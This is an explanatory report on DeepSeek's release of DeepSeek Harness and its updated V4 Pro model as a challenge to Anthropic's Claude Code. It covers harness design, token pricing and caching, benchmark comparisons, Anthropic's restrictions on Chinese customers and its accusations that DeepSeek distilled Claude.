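# DeepSeek's challenge to Anthropic's Claude Code

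## Coding agents, harnesses and the two companies

On 12 August 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced a new team to build a rival to Claude Code, the coding agent of the American company Anthropic. A day later it released a first version of the software, DeepSeek Harness. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, changes, runs and tests code over many steps, while a person sets the task and reviews the result.

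A "harness", the industry term in the product's name, is the software scaffolding around a large language model that lets it manage more complex tasks, according to Bloomberg in The Star's *DeepSeek publicises efforts to challenge Anthropic’s Claude Code*. DeepSeek already had well-regarded models but lacked a harness of its own.

### A model and its harness

A model such as Claude or DeepSeek V4 Pro is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open files, start programs or keep a memory of earlier requests by itself, so the harness does these things for it.

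Suppose an online shop's program has a small bug. The function that averages the item prices in an order crashes when the order is empty, because it divides by zero. The developer types a one-line description of the bug into the coding agent.

The harness puts the developer's request at the end of a longer text, after standing instructions on how to work and a description of each tool the model may call, such as one for reading files and another for editing them. It sends this text to the model, which replies with a short piece of structured text naming the file-reading tool and the file to open. So far nothing has happened on the developer's computer. The harness checks that its permissions allow the step, opens the file, adds the contents to the end of the text and sends the whole thing to the model again.

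This time the model's input includes the faulty function, and the model replies with a proposed edit that replaces one line with a new one that returns zero for an empty order. Depending on the settings, the harness either applies the edit or first asks the developer to approve it. Then it runs the project's tests. If a test fails, perhaps because another part of the program relied on getting a blank instead of a zero, the harness adds the error message to the record and sends it back to the model, which proposes a second edit. Once the tests pass, the model describes the change in an ordinary sentence. The loop ends because that reply doesn't request a tool.

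A bug like this might take five or six rounds. Larger jobs can take hundreds, and then the harness's design matters a great deal. The record of the work can grow longer than the model can read at once, so the harness has to shorten it, and the model then works without whatever the harness dropped. A test run may print ten thousand lines, and the harness passes on perhaps fifty. The harness also determines which commands need a person's approval, which is mostly a security matter.

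The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so any score for a coding agent measures the model and harness together. A company with a strong model can still end up with a weak agent.

### Tokens, caching and open weights

The harness usually runs on the developer's machine and the model in a data centre. The harness sends requests to the model through an interface called the API, and the provider bills for them by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that now has a successor, as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

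Those small sums add up because the model has no memory, so the harness sends the entire record again at every step. Suppose the first request in a task is 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Ten requests then total 10,000 + 12,000 + … + 28,000 = 190,000 input tokens, although the final record is only 28,000 tokens. At $10 per million, the input costs $1.90, and most of that is for text already sent in earlier requests.

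Caching removes much of the waste. The provider stores the results of its computation on the opening stretch of a text. When the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those results and charges less for the repeated tokens, which are called cache hits. In the example, 162,000 of the 190,000 tokens would be cache hits. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the bill for input falls from $1.90 to about 44 cents, excluding any fee for storing the cache. Because the text must match from the first token onward, a harness that changes something near the top, even just the time of day, loses the discount on everything after it.

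The two companies also differ in what they release. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so customers can use the model only through Anthropic or its cloud partners. DeepSeek has published its main models as "open weights", which means anyone can download them. Anyone with enough hardware can then run such a model, adapt it or sell access to it, and competition among sellers pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. DeepSeek Harness is "open source", an older term for software whose source code others may read, change and reuse. A developer can use an open-source harness with a closed model, or the reverse.

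### Claude Code and what it is worth to Anthropic

A group of former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the market-research site Sacra. The company released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and opened it to the general public in the middle of that year. Programmers can use it from the command line or inside their editing software.

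Anthropic described Claude Code in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the company's list of what Claude Code does, which includes planning, writing, debugging and committing code (saving finished changes to a project's history). Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that the product had "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do". Although a prospectus is a sales document, Anthropic did act on this idea in January 2026, when it released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates applications for office workers. Anthropic says people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage.

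Individuals can pay for Claude Code through a monthly subscription, companies sign contracts, and developers can connect it to the API and pay by the token. Most of Anthropic's revenue as a whole comes from payment by use. In mid-2026, 许 reported in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元* that the research firm SemiAnalysis put usage-billed API sales at an estimated 75% to 85% of annualised revenue and consumer subscriptions at about 5%. Customers billed by use pay more when they hand more work to agents, even without a new contract or extra users, so they notice the bill.

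Anthropic's company-wide revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the third quarter alone, it was $16.8 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). The run-rate, which projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, was about $81 billion as of 31 October, according to a filing with the US securities regulator cited by EconoTimes (2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

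The figures for Claude Code alone are older and less firm. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that it passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives more than $6 billion at the end of March, more than $10 billion at the end of April and more than $14 billion by June.

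The June figure suggests that Claude Code makes up somewhere around a quarter of Anthropic's total. It is 30% of the $47 billion total at the end of May, reported in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and a little over 20% of the roughly $65 billion total at the end of July, reported by 虎嗅网. The estimate is rough because the dates don't match and the sources may not count the same things.

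That probably understates how much Anthropic owes to Claude Code. SemiAnalysis attributes a jump in Anthropic's growth to the product, from $3 billion of added annualised revenue in January 2026 to $11 billion in March. It also estimates that Claude Code accounts for more than 7% of all commits on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025 and put Anthropic's share of the coding category at 54%, but AllMind notes that Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic.

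Claude Code's fastest growth was over by the time DeepSeek made its announcement. 虎嗅网 cites TickerTrends data showing that Claude Code grew by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, grew by 20.8%. Codex passed 20 million weekly users soon afterwards. Anthropic's most pressing competitor that summer was therefore OpenAI, another American company, and DeepSeek was entering a market in which two much richer companies were already competing for the same programmers.

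It did have an opening on cost. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described business customers who were unhappy with what they were paying. The most striking story, of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, came second-hand from a consultant and is hard to check. Matt Rogers, the head of Mill, said on the record that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some open models were as good. Anthropic has since worked on the problem. According to its prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

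### DeepSeek before the harness

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, an investment firm in Hangzhou that trades Chinese shares with statistical models and machine learning. High-Flyer bought thousands of Nvidia chips for this work, many of them before the United States restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022. In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company for general AI research, with funding from High-Flyer. DeepSeek hired researchers, trained models and published the results. It had little need to sell anything, because High-Flyer was profitable and DeepSeek had no outside investors in its first years.

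It also charged very little for them. In May 2024 DeepSeek priced its V2 model so low that larger Chinese companies, including Alibaba, cut their own prices within weeks. Most people outside China first heard of the company in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, was free to download, and had cost far less to build, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*. But the most quoted figure, about $5.6 million, was DeepSeek's own estimate for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. It left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

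Part of the saving comes from how DeepSeek builds its models. V3.1, released in August 2025, has 685 billion parameters (roughly, weights), but its "mixture-of-experts" design uses only a fraction of them for any one query, which lowers the cost of each answer. The model is still too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who use DeepSeek's open models pay somebody to run them.

As is typical of the company, DeepSeek announced V3.1 in a message to a group on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and uploaded the files to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a major event. Some of the experts who spoke to Goldman admired V3.1's engineering, though one of them, William Falcon of the developer platform Lightning AI, also said developers found it harder to deploy than the open model OpenAI had just released. OpenAI's chief executive,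 Sam Altman, had told reporters that competition from Chinese open models, including DeepSeek's, was one reason his company released that model.

DeepSeek had a free public chatbot, which reached the top of Apple's US download chart in January 2025, but it built little around the chatbot and left other companies to turn its models into tools for particular kinds of work. Many Chinese firms did so. American firms were more hesitant, although some built applications on R1. From August 2025 DeepSeek's API also accepted requests in Anthropic's format, so developers could keep Claude Code as the harness and run a DeepSeek model inside it.

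## DeepSeek's turn to coding agents, April to July 2026

DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can read a million tokens at once, enough to hold the record of a long coding job.

Long records used to take a lot of computing to process, because a model compares each new token with all the ones before it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, at one million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for stored intermediate results. DeepSeek can also keep those results on disk for later cache hits.

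DeepSeek built separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate their outputs, a technique called distillation. To let agents run commands safely, it also built a platform of sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach. One cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at a time and records every command and its result. DeepSeek was therefore already running agents on a large scale for its own research, but it had no coding agent that customers could install.

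### How well V4 could code

For the public coding tests, DeepSeek ran V4 in a bare in-house harness with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model could take up to 500 steps per task. At its highest reasoning setting, which DeepSeek calls V4-Pro-Max, it fixed 80.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, V4-Pro-Max scored 67.9%, slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 (65.4%) and well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (75.1%). On SWE-bench Pro, it scored 55.4%, behind Opus 4.6 and the Chinese open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. DeepSeek said V4 matched the leading open models on agent tasks and was slightly worse than the best closed ones.

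DeepSeek also made a test from its own work, on the grounds that standard benchmarks often miss what users actually do. It collected about 200 difficult tasks from more than 50 of its engineers, including new features, bug fixes and the restructuring of old code. Each task came with the original code, an environment to run it in and a scoring guide written by people. After checking the tasks for quality, DeepSeek kept 30. These are the results for V4-Pro-Max and the Claude 4.5 models, with the number of tasks that each percentage implies:

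| Model | Pass rate | Tasks passed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-Max | 67% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 73% | 22 |

The highest score DeepSeek recorded for any model was 80%, or 24 tasks.

V4-Pro-Max and Opus 4.5 are one task apart, which is far too close to rank them. For a model that passes 20 of 30 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is about 49% to 81%. V4-Pro-Max's six-task lead over Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence, but DeepSeek's claim that V4-Pro "significantly outperforms" Sonnet 4.5 is strong for a test this small.

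DeepSeek also controlled every stage. Its engineers supplied the tasks, and the company decided which 30 to keep and how to score them. Many of the tasks involve PyTorch, which is used to build AI models, and CUDA, which is used to program Nvidia chips. A good score on these tasks is useful to an AI lab, but it may not predict performance on other work, such as building an online shop.

The Claude models in the table are now old. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the autumn of 2025, and Opus 4.6 was already out when DeepSeek published its report. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and the more capable Fable models. DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro in August. The test shows at most that in April 2026 V4 roughly matched a Claude model about five months older on DeepSeek's own kind of work. That fits the company's estimate that V4 trailed the best models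 by three to six months in reasoning.

DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro for agentic coding in their daily work whether it was ready to be their main coding model. Although they were judging their employer's product, only 52% said yes, while 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no. They complained of trivial mistakes, misread instructions when a request was vague, and occasional over-thinking. A harness can help with some of these problems, for example by instructing the model to ask a question when a request is unclear.

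### Running V4 in other companies' harnesses

Programmers outside DeepSeek who wanted to use V4 as a coding agent had to run it in someone else's harness. DeepSeek's API already accepted requests in Anthropic's format, and by the day V4 came out the company also had a guide to running the new models in Claude Code, *接入 Coding Agents* ("Connecting coding agents").

To use DeepSeek's models in Claude Code, the user installs Claude Code as normal and then changes a few settings. One setting replaces the address of Anthropic's API with DeepSeek's, and another supplies a DeepSeek account key. Claude Code normally uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so further settings substitute V4-Pro for Opus and Sonnet and V4-Flash for Haiku. The user also assigns V4-Pro to subagents, the extra agents that Claude Code starts to do part of a task. The user then opens the project folder, types "claude"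 and works as before, but the requests and the payment for tokens go to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek wrote similar instructions for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. DeepSeek's page for people switching from Claude, *Integrate with Claude Code*, has a section on moving an existing installation to DeepSeek's models.

Other developers built a harness around DeepSeek's models without waiting for the company to build one. *Insiders* (Wang, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Jiazi Light Year, describes DeepSeek-TUI, an open-source terminal agent that became popular among programmers. It can edit files, run commands, search the web and coordinate subagents. Wang attributes its appeal to low cost, long context, easy setup and availability in China.

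This was convenient for DeepSeek, which could sell tokens without writing or maintaining the software. But it had no control over Claude Code, which Anthropic develops for Claude and could change at any time in a way that suited V4 badly. DeepSeek also couldn't easily learn from failures. When an agent goes wrong on a real project, the cause might be a badly designed tool or an important detail the model lost when the record was shortened. Wang argues that a company with both a model and a harness can trace such failures and use them to train the next model. The developers of DeepSeek-TUI can rewrite its prompts and tools but have no say in how DeepSeek trains V4.

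DeepSeek also had a business reason to turn to coding agents. Programmers tend to think of the tool they open every day as the product, and for people running V4 in Claude Code, that tool carried Anthropic's name. Wang thinks AI companies were now competing for a place in programmers' daily work, where DeepSeek had a good model but no official product. This is plausible, since DeepSeek's own test results put its models only months behind Anthropic's, while Claude Code had been on the market for more than a year.

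### The May job advertisements

Deli Chen, a senior researcher who joined DeepSeek in 2023 and often speaks for it in public, announced the plan on X on 20 May. According to the text of the post in ForkLog's *DeepSeek to Challenge Claude Code and Codex with New Initiative* (2026), he wrote that DeepSeek was forming a team to build "Code Harness from the ground up", and joked that people could call it "DeepSeek Code or something like this". DeepSeek did not formally announce the team until August.

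DeepSeek's choice of rival was also public. Liu (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Starts Hiring for Agent Harness Team*, quotes Chen as saying the project aimed to "benchmark against Claude Code". The phrase probably translates 对标, a Chinese business term for taking a competitor as the standard to match. People close to DeepSeek described the same aim to Wang.

DeepSeek advertised jobs in Beijing for product managers and research and development engineers. The advertisements included the formula "Model + Harness = Agent" and defined the harness as all the work outside the model.

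The product manager would plan the harness and deal with researchers, engineers, open-source developers and users. DeepSeek also wanted the manager to work closely with the researchers who train its models, so that the model and harness would develop together. This supports Wang's argument about learning from failures, although DeepSeek did not say in the advertisements what data it would collect or how it would use it.

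Candidates needed deep, hands-on experience with competing products. Liu's list includes Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, OpenCode and GitHub Copilot, all mainly for programmers, as well as Anthropic's Cowork and more general agents such as Manus and OpenClaw. According to ForkLog, candidates also had to understand the loop in which an agent works, systems of several agents, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools and data. They also had to know about "vibe coding", in which a person describes what they want, lets the AI write the program, and checks the code little or not at all.

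Cowork's inclusion on the list suggests that DeepSeek was thinking about more than code from the start. The advertisements also mentioned a desktop agent that the new staff would help develop from beginning to end. DeepSeek did not say what form it would take.

The hiring marked a change for a company that had mostly left products to others. In November 2025 Chen had told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that DeepSeek had dropped many side projects to concentrate on the most advanced AI. Six months later it was entering a market where ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had coding assistants. Liu also reports speculation that DeepSeek's recent fundraising had given it more room to develop products.

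### Deep Code is not DeepSeek's harness

In early July, some Chinese headlines gave the impression that the product had already arrived. For example, the technology news site IT之家 published *DeepSeek有了属于自己的“Claude Code”工具，Deep Code开源 AI 编程助手上线* (2026), whose title begins "DeepSeek has a 'Claude Code' tool of its own". The tool was Deep Code, an open-source coding agent that had just appeared in DeepSeek's API documentation.

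Deep Code resembles what DeepSeek was hiring people to make. Its developers designed it for the V4 models, and it runs in the terminal or as an add-on to the VS Code editor. It can read and change files, run commands and save a record of each project's work, so the user can return to a task without explaining it again. It also works with models from other providers.

But the source code address that IT之家 printed at the end of the article belongs to an account named "lessweb", while DeepSeek publishes its own software under "deepseek-ai". DeepSeek's documentation also gives instructions for Claude Code and OpenCode, so a tool's inclusion there doesn't show that DeepSeek made it. The dates also make the headline unlikely, since Deep Code's first version came out in May, when Chen was looking for people to build DeepSeek's harness from scratch.

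### Anthropic's limits on Chinese customers

Programmers in China could not officially buy Claude Code, the product DeepSeek wanted to match, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude there. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to many Chinese-owned businesses abroad. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in China or another unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates.

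Anthropic's main reason was security. It argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, regardless of what their leaders want. It also said such companies could distill Claude to improve their own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already been calling for technological sanctions on China, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted.

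The rule did not keep everyone out, since DeepSeek evidently expected to find people in Beijing with deep experience of Claude Code and Cowork. But according to Wang, price, unreliable access, account restrictions and company compliance rules deterred many Chinese developers from using Claude Code. A domestic harness would have none of the access problems. The restrictions were also a good reason for DeepSeek not to depend on Claude Code as the main way of using V4.

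### The accusation that DeepSeek trained on Claude

On 23 February 2026, two months before V4 came out, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to train their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It is normal for a company to distill its own models, as DeepSeek did with V4's specialists, but Anthropic's terms do not allow competitors to distill Claude.

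Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 of the exchanges, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. It said the accounts were coordinated, with identical patterns, shared payment methods and matching timing, and that it had traced them to particular researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata. Some requests allegedly had Claude write step-by-step reasoning or grade answers against a scoring guide. Others allegedly asked for politically safe versions of sensitive questions, which Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted so it could train its models to avoid censored subjects.

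It is hard to tell what this contributed to V4's coding. Anthropic wrote that all three campaigns targeted Claude's strengths in coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, but coding isn't on its specific list for DeepSeek, as it is for Moonshot and MiniMax. The number of exchanges is also small, although good examples can have a large effect late in training. Anthropic's accusation doesn't include any measure of how much the material improved V4, if DeepSeek used it for V4 at all.

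In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 80 times the February figure. It also alleged that DeepSeek looked for customers who were running its models in Claude Code, OpenCode and similar harnesses, silently passed some of their requests to Claude Opus, sent back Claude's answers, and kept the exchanges for training.

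If Anthropic is right, some people who thought they were trying V4 in Claude Code that July were using Claude, and their opinions of V4 are unreliable. DeepSeek published its results in April, before this period. The customers' data also went to a company they had not chosen. Anthropic says the requests it received included a Chinese technology company's internal documents and working login details for a Russian government database.

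Anthropic holds the account records behind these claims, and it competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls on chips. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of using "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" against US models. The agencies' accusation supports Anthropic's claims, but it may not be fully independent evidence, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

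When TechInformed covered the February accusation, neither DeepSeek nor the other two companies had responded publicly or to reporters. The Chinese government responded to the wider American campaign that summer, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make its Kimi K3. In a statement translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the claims "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The statement did not address the accounts and requests that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek.

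## What DeepSeek announced on 12 and 13 August 2026

DeepSeek made its harness team public through a WeChat account named "DeepSeek Harness Team", which had no posts. Chinese reporters found the account on 11 August, a day before the news spread abroad. Its verified owner was a Beijing company wholly owned by DeepSeek's Hangzhou company, according to 东方财富网's *深度求索开设“DeepSeek Harness团队”公众号* (2026), so the account was genuine.

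On 12 August, Bloomberg reported on the account and on DeepSeek's job listings for the team. In one listing, DeepSeek wrote that it was trying to turn its models into cutting-edge agentic products. Bloomberg presented this as a challenge to Claude Code. According to The Star, DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg's request for comment, which was sent after business hours.

Deli Chen had named Claude Code as the benchmark in May, so Bloomberg had good grounds for the comparison. But DeepSeek did not name any competitor on the page it put up for the harness a day later.

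### The team and its private test

Cui Tianyi (崔添翼) heads the team. In late June he wrote that he was interviewing candidates every day and was still very short of people. He was looking for researchers, engineers and product managers. Foreigners could apply if they could work in Chinese, and the engineering listing required no particular work experience, according to 凤凰网科技's *深度求索注册“Deepseek Harness团队”公众号 主攻代码智能体产品* (2026).

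DeepSeek was also hiring for related work elsewhere in the company. 雷科技's *DeepSeek智能体曝光！人人用得起的Agent？* mentions openings for engineers to prepare data for coding agents, and for product managers to prepare data for general agents that help with office work, daily life and search. 雷科技 couldn't tell whether DeepSeek would first release a coding agent like Claude Code or a more general desktop agent.

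A version of the software already existed by then. DeepSeek had mentioned the harness by name on 31 July, in a note on how it had tested V4-Flash. On 1 August Cui publicly invited developers worldwide to test it privately, with preference for those who had worked on open-source harnesses. *Harness正式浮出水面，DeepSeek不再只做模型* (凌, 2026) reports that applicants had to submit their code-hosting account and examples of their work.

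### V4 Pro appears, and its notices vanish

Late on 12 August, Beijing time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 appeared on the pricing page of DeepSeek's API documentation. IT之家's *DeepSeek 官网 API 文档新增“DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813”模型* (2026) reported the new model at 23:41, before DeepSeek had published a full announcement. DeepSeek did tell members of its official WeChat group, where it also posted a table of test results. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on AI, linked to a reseller's page because he could find no obvious announcement from DeepSeek. He later added that the 893-gigabyte weights were available to download.

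DeepSeek put up a banner on its website and a notice on its developer platform, then removed both on 13 August. 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版突遭撤回* reported the removal at 19:08, less than 24 hours after the model appeared. The headline, which translates as "DeepSeek V4 Pro official version suddenly withdrawn", overstated what had happened, because the model was still in the API documentation and developers could still use it.

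DeepSeek did not explain the removal. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness，“杀死”Agent黑箱* reports that some developers noticed a burst of repairs to the model's files on Hugging Face and suspected that the weights' configuration didn't match the software that runs the model. A mismatch would also explain why some early users found the model worse than its published scores. But the repairs don't show why the notices disappeared. The "0813" in the name stands for 13 August, so DeepSeek may have published the notices too early.

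The announcement was back that evening. At 21:47, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro 正式版上线* (杨, 2026) gave the announcement's text, which included higher API prices that would take effect on 17 August. DeepSeek had also released the harness by then, as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek Harness 的开发者预览版（v0.1 版本）开放测试* (2026) had reported at 21:12.

### What changed in V4 Pro

In August, DeepSeek released the finished version of V4 Pro, which it had previewed in April. DeepSeek said the model's ability to work as an agent had improved greatly, especially in real use by customers.

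DeepSeek added V4 Pro support for OpenAI's Responses API, the format Codex uses, and supplied a script that sets up Codex in one step. V4-Flash had gained the same support two weeks earlier. Because DeepSeek already accepted requests in Anthropic's format, developers could now run V4 Pro in either Claude Code or Codex, the two leading coding agents, without a separate program to translate requests.

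Developers could also choose how much the model reasons before it answers. DeepSeek recommended the "low" setting for simple tasks, "high" for everyday agent work and "max" for the hardest problems. More reasoning usually produces more output tokens, so the setting affects speed and cost.

DeepSeek published ten sets of scores with the release. This table compares them with the results for V4-Flash, which DeepSeek had updated on 31 July:

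| Test | What the model has to do | V4-Flash, July | V4 Pro, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools / with tools | Answer expert academic questions | 37.8 / 51.5 | 42.7 / 60.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete command-line tasks | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| NL2Repo | Build a software project from a description | 54.2 | 61.5 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known security flaws | 76.7 | 83.3 |
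| DeepSWE | Carry out software engineering tasks | 54.4 | 62.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Complete tasks that need many tools | 70.3 | 74.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do professional work in various fields | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| AutomationBench (public part) | Automate business tasks | 25.1 | 31.8 |
| DSBench-FullStack | Build complete applications | 68.7 | 71.1 |
| DSBench-Hard | Solve hard coding problems | 59.6 | 67.2 |

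The last two are DeepSeek's own private tests, so nobody else can repeat them. Most of the scores are in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). The V4-Flash scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, which reproduces DeepSeek's comparison table. The table also has results for the April preview and for other companies' models.

Those figures support the claim about agents. V4 Pro rose from 72.1 to 87.9 on Terminal-Bench, from 38.5 to 61.5 on NL2Repo and from 52.7 to 83.3 on CyberGym. It gained five points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, which only requires answering questions.

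V4 Pro had mixed results against Anthropic's models. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench, where Opus scored 85.0, but lost on NL2Repo, 61.5 to 69.7. It was a tenth of a point behind Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench and more than ten points behind on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. It trailed Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on most tests in the table, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). DeepSeek did not include Claude Opus 5, which was already available.

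The scores also don't measure how well the harness works in its normal form, which developers could download that evening. DeepSeek had run the public coding tests for V4-Flash in the harness's "minimal mode", which gives the model only a tool for running commands and a file editor. Its August entry for V4 Pro did not specify the harness, but DeepSeek used minimal mode again for another V4 model a week later. Minimal mode is useful for comparing models because the harness contributes so little.

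Independent testers also found V4 Pro much better than April's version, but not among the very best models. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) ranked it 18th on the company's combined index, with 52.37%, up from 42.89% for the earlier V4. On SWE-bench Verified, it came second of 82 models with 96.4%, behind Opus 5 with 97.0%. Vals AI calculated a cost of $0.02 per test for V4 Pro and $1.29 for Opus 5. These figures predate DeepSeek's price rise, but V4 Pro would still have been far cheaper on this benchmark after it. Caixin reported that V4 Pro scored 53 on the index of another testing firm, Artificial Analysis, level with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and behind at least eight others.

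A model that ranks second at fixing bugs and 18th overall may still be a good choice for a coding agent. It is a weaker basis for the general office agent that some of DeepSeek's job listings pointed to.

### Version 0.1 of DeepSeek Harness

DeepSeek released the harness as a "developer preview" for people who build agent harnesses, a narrower audience than the programmers who use Claude Code for their daily work. After installing the free program Node.js, users could start the harness with one command and use it in a web browser on their own computer. They could also download the source code and build it themselves.

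DeepSeek built the harness from plugins. The company's main promise was that developers could replace any part, including the model and the user interface, without rewriting the rest. It also promised a complete record of the model's inputs and actions.

DeepSeek published the code under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence. Anyone may use, change or sell the software, even as part of a closed commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. A competitor could therefore build a paid coding agent on DeepSeek Harness without paying DeepSeek. The software comes with no warranty.

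DeepSeek released the preview with a warning near the top of the project's introductory file on GitHub: "THERE WILL BE COMPATIBILITY-BREAKING CHANGES." A plugin that worked with version 0.1 might stop working after an update, and its developer would have to repair it. DeepSeek also acknowledged that many details still needed work. This is normal for a version 0.1, but it made the software a risky choice for a company that needed a dependable tool.

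Reporters disagreed about what DeepSeek had released. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) compared Harness with Anthropic's agent for office workers. *DeepSeek正式开源Harness* (杨, 2026), published the same night, argued that it was more than a DeepSeek version of Claude Code or Codex, because developers could replace even the loop that runs the agent. Harness could do a coding agent's basic work, but it was closer to a kit for building a coding agent than to a finished product like Claude Code.

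### First reactions

The project collected 33,000 stars on GitHub within hours, according to i-SCOOP, and had about 152,000 by 18 August, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness 背后，梁文锋的野心*. A star works like a public bookmark and takes one click, so these figures measure attention and are a poor guide to how many people ran the software.

Some of the enthusiasm was about not depending on Anthropic. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek Harness预览版来了 AI编程工具要打响开源之战？* (2026) quotes one user who was glad not to have to live under Anthropic's rule, another who called it the day to say goodbye to Claude Code, and a developer who found the project "very cool and very early". The article itself treats talk of replacing Claude Code as premature.

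A small, early hands-on test in the 钛媒体 article about the harness was favourable. The reviewers gave V4 Pro the opening of *The Lord of the Rings* and asked for a 3D scene of the birthday party. The same model in the same harness produced a crude scene when given a long list of requirements and a recognisable one when given a short statement of the goal. The reviewers saw no errors or lost context in either run, but they thought ordinary users would struggle to get much out of the harness for now.

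They also found that 99% of the input came from the cache, compared with 98% when they had used V4 Pro in Claude Code the day before. That halves the share of input billed at full price, from 2% to 1%. The two runs used different tasks, however, so the difference may have nothing to do with the harness.

### A free harness and a paid model

Several Chinese commentators saw the release as part of a larger plan. 钛媒体 compared the open-source harness to a free motorway whose builder waits for traffic and then charges more for fuel. In its view, DeepSeek wanted its harness to become the standard way of building agents, because once harnesses are open and interchangeable, the model is the part still worth paying for. DeepSeek announced a price rise the same evening, which invited the comparison.

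The later 钛媒体 article on Liang Wenfeng's ambitions makes the economic argument more carefully. A harness and a model are complements, like a printer and ink. If a free harness makes agents cheaper to build, people build more of them, and each agent may call a model many times in one task. DeepSeek can earn more even if many of those calls go to other companies, as long as the market grows fast enough.

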